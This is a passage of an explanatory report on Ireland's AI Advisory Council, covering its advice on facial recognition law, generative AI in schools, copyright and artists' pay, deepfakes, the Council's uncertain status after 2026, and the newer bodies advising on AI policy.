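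The Government also widened the Bill late in its passage. According to The Gist's *Ireland's Biometric Laundromat*, the text that the Dáil passed in May 2026 did not include the fourth purpose, cooperation with foreign police. This purpose covers any criminal offence, however minor, whereas gardaí need a serious offence for their own investigations. That difference is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act. The Gist argued that foreign forces could now avoid judicial oversight at home by sending their footage to Ireland. This prediction is speculative, since each search must still be necessary and proportionate, and The Gist cited no force that planned to try it.

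The Act takes effect only when the minister makes an order, and the minister appears not to have made one by early December 2026. A second law is due to cover identifying people against a database, both live and from recordings. Much of the Council's advice applies more directly to that law, particularly its demand that legislation define which images a police database may contain.

### Generative AI in education

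The AI Advisory Council's *AI and Education* (2025) covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a request. The Council found that responses in schools and colleges ranged from banning these tools to building them into lessons, "sometimes within earshot of each other". Some universities had agreed policies, while others left the decision to each lecturer. Students and parents often did not know what was allowed.

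The Council made four recommendations. The Government should publish consistent guidelines for every level of education and update them quickly as the technology changes. It should lead AI training for teachers as a core part of their professional development. All teachers and students should have free, private and secure AI tools. Once the guidelines are published, the Government should hold a national conversation with teachers and their unions, parents, students and technology companies, and monitor how students' use of AI affects education.

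On cheating, the Council said that methods of detecting AI-written work "do not and will not work". It cited no study for this, and its prediction about future methods is harder to support than its claim about current ones. It concluded that teachers should instead use AI constructively and teach students to question its output. This is reasonable for coursework, but the Council did not discuss supervised exams, the obvious alternative when a teacher needs to know what a student can do unaided.

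The Council wanted the guidelines to be consistent, but also wanted each school or college to be free to set its own policy, even if the policies conflicted. National principles with local details might satisfy both aims, but a student who moved between schools could still face contradictory rules, which was the confusion the Council had complained about.

The Council did not estimate the cost of its proposal for free tools, which is probably the most expensive of the four. It proposed them because families and schools differ in what they can pay, and because AI companies' support for the Irish language was very limited. Irish-language schools (Gaelscoileanna) therefore had to choose between a tool that worked badly in Irish and no tool. The Council also wanted a guarantee that developers would not train their models on classroom data, which may be difficult to get if schools rely on the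 free versions of commercial products.

The Government had already promised guidelines for teachers and school leaders in its November 2024 update of the national AI strategy, and the Department of Education was developing them when the Council wrote its paper. So the Council was mainly pressing for speed and coordination. A secondary teacher writing in TeachNet's *Unpacking the Irish AI Advisory Council Report* welcomed the paper as something tangible after two years of uncertainty, but wondered if it was only a tentative first step. The teacher wrote that most Irish teenagers already had a "homework genie" in apps such as Snapchat, while their teachers were often unprepared.

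Members of the Council were directly involved in the follow-up in higher education. The Higher Education Authority's *Generative AI in Higher Education Teaching and Learning* (2025) reported on a national consultation that the Authority, a state agency, had commissioned as a step towards national guidelines. More than 80 people took part in ten focus groups and a leadership summit, according to Careers News' *Generative AI in Higher Education*, and the report called for urgent coordination to keep institutions from each taking a different approach. The Council had raised much the same concern seven months earlier.

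The Authority also issued a set of principles in *Generative AI in Higher Education Teaching & Learning*, by O'Sullivan, Lowry and colleagues. They thanked two officials from the department for higher education and three Council members who had worked on the education paper, Alan Smeaton, Barry O'Sullivan and Susan Leavy. These acknowledgements are one of the clearer links between a Council paper and later policy, although university professors who specialise in AI might well have been consulted anyway. Principles and training also cost less than providing free tools to every student.

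### Copyright and artists' incomes

The AI Advisory Council's *The Impact of AI on Ireland's Creative Sector* (2025) is the most contentious of the three papers. It opens with a forecast that generative AI could put 24% of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028. The forecast comes from a study for CISAC, a confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, so the study's sponsor has a stake in the issue.

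AI companies copy large collections of text, images and music to train their models, often without a licence for all of it. Irish law allows such copying for commercial purposes unless the author has expressly opted out. The EU directive on which the law is based gives this choice to the rightsholder, who may be someone else. If a songwriter has sold a song to a publisher, for example, it is unclear which of them must object. The Council asked for clear guidance. The Department of Enterprise, which is responsible for copyright, was already reviewing the inconsistency.

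The Council also favoured collective licensing, under which an organisation licenses many creators' works together and distributes the royalties. It looked at a Spanish draft law that would include creators who had not joined such an organisation unless they opted out. This would save AI developers from negotiating with thousands of people, but artists who didn't hear about the scheme or understand it would license their work by default. The Council acknowledged that opt-outs disadvantage smaller creators and asked for safeguards. For a proposed EU collection of cultural works for training AI, it preferred that creators opt in and receive payment.

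Irish law currently gives copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for it. The Council proposed reserving copyright for human authors and creating a separate, shorter right in AI-generated works, perhaps for five years. It argued that this would protect artists from "a flood of free AI-generated works". The argument is not very convincing, because an exclusive right gives companies another reason to produce AI music, and they could still release it for free.

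To help artists directly, the Council proposed grants or tax incentives for adopting AI tools, training, and innovation hubs where artists and technologists could work together. It also wanted to extend Ireland's basic income pilot for artists to creators who lose work to AI. These creators would have to show a measurable loss "directly attributable" to generative AI. Few could do so, because an illustrator who loses commissions, for example, rarely knows whether the client switched to AI, cut the budget or hired someone else.

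Kris Shrishak argued that the paper served AI companies better than artists. That criticism fits the paper's proposals for opt-out licensing and a new right in AI works, but not those on income and consent. The sub-group that drafted the paper included Emma Redmond of OpenAI, but also Bernard Harbor, from the trade union side, and its chair, Barry Scannell, who had once worked for songwriters. The paper does not record who argued for what. Abeba Birhane supported several of its points but declined to endorse it in full, the only dissent recorded in the three papers.

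An artists' group, the ICIF, welcomed the paper and asked for a seat on the Council, according to the Irish Examiner's *Irish artists appeal to Government to stop AI from profiting*. In July 2026, Aengus Ó Snodaigh, culture spokesperson of the opposition party Sinn Féin, tabled a parliamentary motion on the issue. Complete Music Update (2026) reported that he wanted new legislation on licensing, fair pay and personality rights, state arts funding for human creators only, and a place for the creative industries on the Council. The motion suggests that the Government had not settled the main questions of copyright and pay seventeen months after the paper.

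### Deepfakes

At the start of its paper on the creative sector, the Council asked the Government to consider a specific law against creating a deepfake of someone without their consent. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made imitation of a person's face, body or voice. The eight recommendations at the end of the paper are less direct. They include a "personality right", which would let people act against unauthorised digital imitations of themselves, and safeguards like those that American actors won after their 2023 strike. Those terms require a producer to get an actor's written consent before making a digital replica, and the protection continues after death unless the actor has waived it. The Irish Times' *Performers should have Hollywood-style AI protections, advisory group warns* (2025) described these terms as laws, but they come from an agreement between a union and the studios. An Irish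 statute could also protect people who have no union to bargain for them.

The subject became urgent in January 2026, after users of Grok, the AI tool on the social media platform X, generated sexualised images of real people, including children. The Council published new advice within weeks. It judged Irish law "sufficiently robust", according to Irish Legal News' *Ireland told to use EU presidency*, and focused on EU law. Ireland was to hold the presidency of the EU Council, where national ministers negotiate legislation, in the second half of 2026. The Advisory Council urged the Government to use that position to have the EU AI Act ban the generation of child sexual abuse material and of intimate images without consent. It also recommended simple guidance for victims on reporting images, a common system for classifying online harms, and a public information campaign. In the Department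 of Enterprise's *Minister Smyth welcomes advice from AI Advisory Council*, it warned that some users might not realise they could be breaking the law.

Ministers accepted all of these recommendations within days, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok scandal*. This response was far quicker and firmer than any that the three longer papers received. Ministers were less sure than the Council about Irish law and asked the Attorney General and the Minister for Justice to consider further measures.

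Their caution was sensible. Niamh Smyth said in The Irish Times' *Ireland should use EU presidency ‘to ban AI tools’* (2026) that creating such images, as well as sharing them, was already illegal in Ireland. The Law Society of Ireland's *Bad robot* described narrower laws, with a 2020 Act that criminalises distributing intimate images without consent and a separate ban on producing child sexual abuse material. On that account, it is less clear that someone who makes a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeps it private commits an offence. The Law Society of Ireland's *CnaM calls for stronger laws on AI images* (2026) reported that Jeremy Godfrey, head of the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, told the Joint Committee on AI in February 2026 that the State should consider stronger laws.

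Before Ireland's presidency started, EU governments agreed to add bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual content to the EU AI Act, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU Council Strengthens AI Act with New Prohibitions*. The change also needs the European Parliament's approval. The proposed bans are much narrower than the law the Advisory Council suggested in 2025. For example, they would cover a fake sexual image of an actor, but not a cloned voice used without permission to sell insurance.

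## What happened to the Council after its first two years?

It is unclear whether the AI Advisory Council still exists. The Government set it up in January 2024 for "an initial period of two years", which ended in January 2026. The word "initial" implies that officials thought they might extend the Council's term, but the Government does not appear to have announced that it has extended, replaced or closed the Council.

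### Does the Council still exist?

The Council advised ministers on sexualised deepfakes after the Grok scandal, around the time its term ended. In March 2026 the Department of Enterprise still had a Government of Ireland list of all 15 members on its website. The list is weak evidence of what happened after the term ended, because it was out of date. It used the Department's old name and gave Bronagh Riordan's employer as Primark, which she had left for EY.

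A second official page, from the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, is better evidence. In July 2026 it still described the Council in the present tense, with Patricia Scanlon as chair. It also covers the national strategy of February 2026, so an official must have edited it after the Council's two years were up, but may have added the strategy without updating the paragraph on the Council.

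In August, however, Peter Burke, the Minister for Enterprise, said that "two former members" of the Council, Deirdre Ahern and Alan Smeaton, had agreed to join the board of the AI Office of Ireland, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. The Law Society Gazette's *Mary Doyle first chair of Ireland’s AI Office* (2026) also called them former members, but it was reporting the Department's announcement and probably took the description from it.

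Burke's wording fits two explanations. The whole Council may have lapsed, in which case all 15 people on the list are former members. Or the Council may have continued after Ahern and Smeaton left, perhaps because it would be awkward for them to advise ministers on AI policy while overseeing the office that coordinates AI regulation. Burke gave no date or reason for their departure. In July, Aengus Ó Snodaigh of Sinn Féin asked for the creative industries to have a place on the Council, so he evidently assumed it would continue.

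The Council probably continued for a while after January without any public formal decision. It is much harder to say whether it was still meeting by the summer. A new call for members, like the one in September 2024, or a clear answer from a minister in the Dáil would settle the question.

Scanlon was no longer AI Ambassador by May 2026, when the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment described her as someone who "previously served as Ireland's first AI ambassador". It is unclear when she stepped down or whether anyone succeeded her. The Government originally specified that the AI Ambassador would chair the Council, so if it renewed the Council, it would need either a new ambassador or a different rule for choosing the chair.

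### The proposal to make it permanent

In December 2025, about a month before the two years ended, the Joint Committee on AI recommended that the Government make the Council permanent, fund it and make it broadly representative of society, according to eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation*. The Government does not appear to have replied.

This would be a big change for a council of volunteers who, as Calleary had told the Oireachtas, speak only for themselves. There is a good case for that design. It is cheap, and it lets members change their minds or accept a compromise during a meeting without first consulting an organisation. They can also say things that their profession or employer would rather they didn't.

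Funding is probably the easiest part of the committee's proposal to defend. A professor can often treat the 5 to 15 days a year as part of the job, and a large technology company can spare an employee. A self-employed illustrator would lose up to three weeks' income, and a schoolteacher would need someone to cover her classes. An unpaid council will therefore tend to attract the kind of people this one did, whatever the minister intends. Funding could also pay for research, including costings. Some of the Council's proposals were easier for ministers to set aside because they had no costings.

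The doubt over the Council's status in 2026 is an argument for making it permanent, because people who want to give evidence to an advisory body, or to hold ministers to its advice, need to know that it exists. There is also more work for it to do. For example, the planned second law on police facial recognition raises several of the questions that the Council examined in 2024.

But a permanent council could be less independent. A body that needs its budget renewed every year has a reason to soften its criticism of ministers, while volunteers on a fixed term have little to lose by speaking freely. Putting the Council in law, with a defined remit and fixed terms for its members, would reduce this risk. Without a basis in law, even a permanent council could be abolished if a later minister lost interest in it.

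The case for making the Council "broadly representative" depends on what the phrase means. If unions, employers, artists' groups and charities each sent a delegate, the members would have to defend their organisations' positions, and the Council's papers would become negotiated texts. Such a council would also add little, because Ireland already has a body of roughly that kind, the National Economic and Social Council (NESC), which brings together employers, unions, farmers, and voluntary and environmental groups to advise the Taoiseach. NESC published its own report on AI on 28 April 2026, which set out five priority areas for safe and responsible development and use, and the Government welcomed it the same day, according to the Department of the Taoiseach's *NESC Report* (2026).

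The phrase could also mean choosing individuals from more walks of life, who would still speak for themselves. A teacher and a working musician could then join without any change to Calleary's rule. This seems the better reading, and it would address most of the complaints about who was missing from the Council.

Ministers themselves have not been strict about the distinction. Niamh Smyth, the Minister of State for AI, told the Dáil in February 2025 that "different industries are represented in the council" (Oireachtas, 2025). She gave law, healthcare, technology and education as examples, although no member on the official list held a post in healthcare.

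### Which bodies now advise on or steer AI policy?

The Government created or announced several other bodies in 2026. Some have names that are easily confused with the Council's, but they do different jobs.

| Body | Legal basis | Task | Responsible minister | Known members from the Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Advisory Council | Ministerial appointment | Independent advice on any AI issue, including subjects it chooses | Minister for Enterprise | – |
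| Board of the AI Office of Ireland | Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 | Governance and oversight of the Office | Minister for Enterprise | Deirdre Ahern, Alan Smeaton |
| AI Advisory Unit | Commitment in the national strategy | Technical help for public bodies that use AI | Minister for Public Expenditure | None known |
| National Science Advice Forum | Ministerial appointment | Scientific advice on national policy | Minister for Further and Higher Education | Deirdre Ahern, Barry O'Sullivan |
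| Cabinet committee on AI (planned) | Government decision | Ministerial direction on AI regulation and impact | Taoiseach | None |

The board has the strongest legal basis of the new bodies and the narrowest remit. Its seven members are responsible for one organisation, the AI Office, which has statutory duties and a chief executive, Paul Byrne. Burke and Smyth welcomed his appointment in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). The board can't decide to spend a few months on schools or the arts, as the Council did, but it has more control over what happens within its field. Ahern, who had urged parliament to support a well-resourced AI office, now helps to oversee the AI Office as a board member.

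The Joint Committee on AI was worried about the Office's independence. In its first report, it warned of conflicts of interest if the State both used AI and supported the regulators. In its second, on 9 June 2026, it recommended placing the Office outside any government department, according to foxxelabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026). The Act did make the Office an independent statutory body. But the minister approves the board's members, and one of them, Michelle Kearney, works in the Department of Enterprise, where she led the work to set up the Office. She presumably knows more about it than anyone else on the board, which is a good reason to appoint her, but her appointment also gives the Department a seat on a body that is supposed to be independent of it.

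Two other board members work for private companies. The Department described their employers only as a financial services company based in Ireland and a global digital media company, but the Law Society Gazette named the companies as Carne and Shutterstock. Shutterstock, a stock-image business, has an interest in how Ireland applies rules on AI-generated content. The question of members' outside interests, which the Council never publicly resolved, therefore also arises on the new board that Ahern and Smeaton have joined.

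Parliament had little time to examine these arrangements. The Oireachtas' *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of both houses, noted in July that the committee had not yet published its report on the outline of the Bill. The briefing also left out a planned detailed comparison with other EU countries for lack of time. The Bill became law on 21 July.

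The AI Advisory Unit perhaps has the job least like the Council's, despite having the most similar name. *Digital Ireland*, the Department of the Taoiseach's national strategy of February 2026, promised a unit to give departments and other public bodies "advice and technical expertise" on putting AI systems into use. If a public body wanted software to sort grant applications, the unit could help it choose and install a product. The Council could consider whether software should sort the applications at all, and could publish its answer even if the minister disliked it. It is unclear whether the unit has started work.

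The same strategy includes a fellowship programme, run by the funding agency Research Ireland, that will place AI researchers inside departments. Both plans would give the State more in-house expertise, which it badly needs to buy AI systems sensibly. But a researcher inside a department is not well placed to criticise it in public.

The National Science Advice Forum is the closest in form to the Council. James Lawless, the Minister for Further and Higher Education, appointed its first 12 members on 26 February 2026, including Ahern and Barry O'Sullivan, according to the ADAPT Centre's *Minister Lawless appoints first members of new National Science Advice Forum* (2026). The Forum is meant to strengthen scientific input into national policy, so its members will have to divide their attention between AI and every other scientific question facing the Government. It could be useful where AI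 overlaps with another field, such as medicine or energy, but it is unlikely to produce anything as detailed as the Council's paper on facial recognition unless AI becomes one of its priorities.

The Cabinet committee would be the most powerful of these bodies because ministers, unlike advisers, can settle disputes between departments. The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee on regulation and impact* (2026) reported that Micheál Martin, the Taoiseach, was due to bring plans for it to Cabinet on 13 October 2026, during an AI summit in Dublin. It is unclear whether the committee has met. The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026) reported that ministers were due in November to consider a Government paper arguing that AI should prompt them to rethink how government operates, and should improve services and waiting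 times. That paper was for a Cabinet committee, though not necessarily the new one.

A committee of ministers does not replace independent advice. The Irish Times reported that, the day after the plan was due at Cabinet, Martin said AI would not cause "displacement" in the public service and urged critics of the technology to focus on its positives. He may be right about the public service, but a committee whose chair has a settled public position needs to hear from people who are free to disagree. If the Council is still operating, the new committee would be a more obvious place to send its advice than the committee on the economy.

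Individual departments are also setting up their own advisory bodies. The Department of Education plans a taskforce on the appropriate and ethical use of AI in teaching and assessment, especially in the reformed senior years of secondary school. It had promised this in May 2025, three months after the Council published its education paper. The Government of Ireland's *AI in Schools External Advisory Taskforce to be established* left the membership and terms of reference for a later announcement. A specialist taskforce should know more about exams than the Council did, but it would be less likely to notice a problem that schools share with others, such as employers or the police. None of the newer bodies has the Council's freedom to take up any AI issue it thinks ministers are neglecting.

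The three Council members known to have joined the newer bodies are all professors. Ahern sits on both the AI Office's board and the Forum, and she became chair of the Company Law Review Group in 2026. Nobody from the AI and cloud companies represented on the Council joined the AI Office's board.
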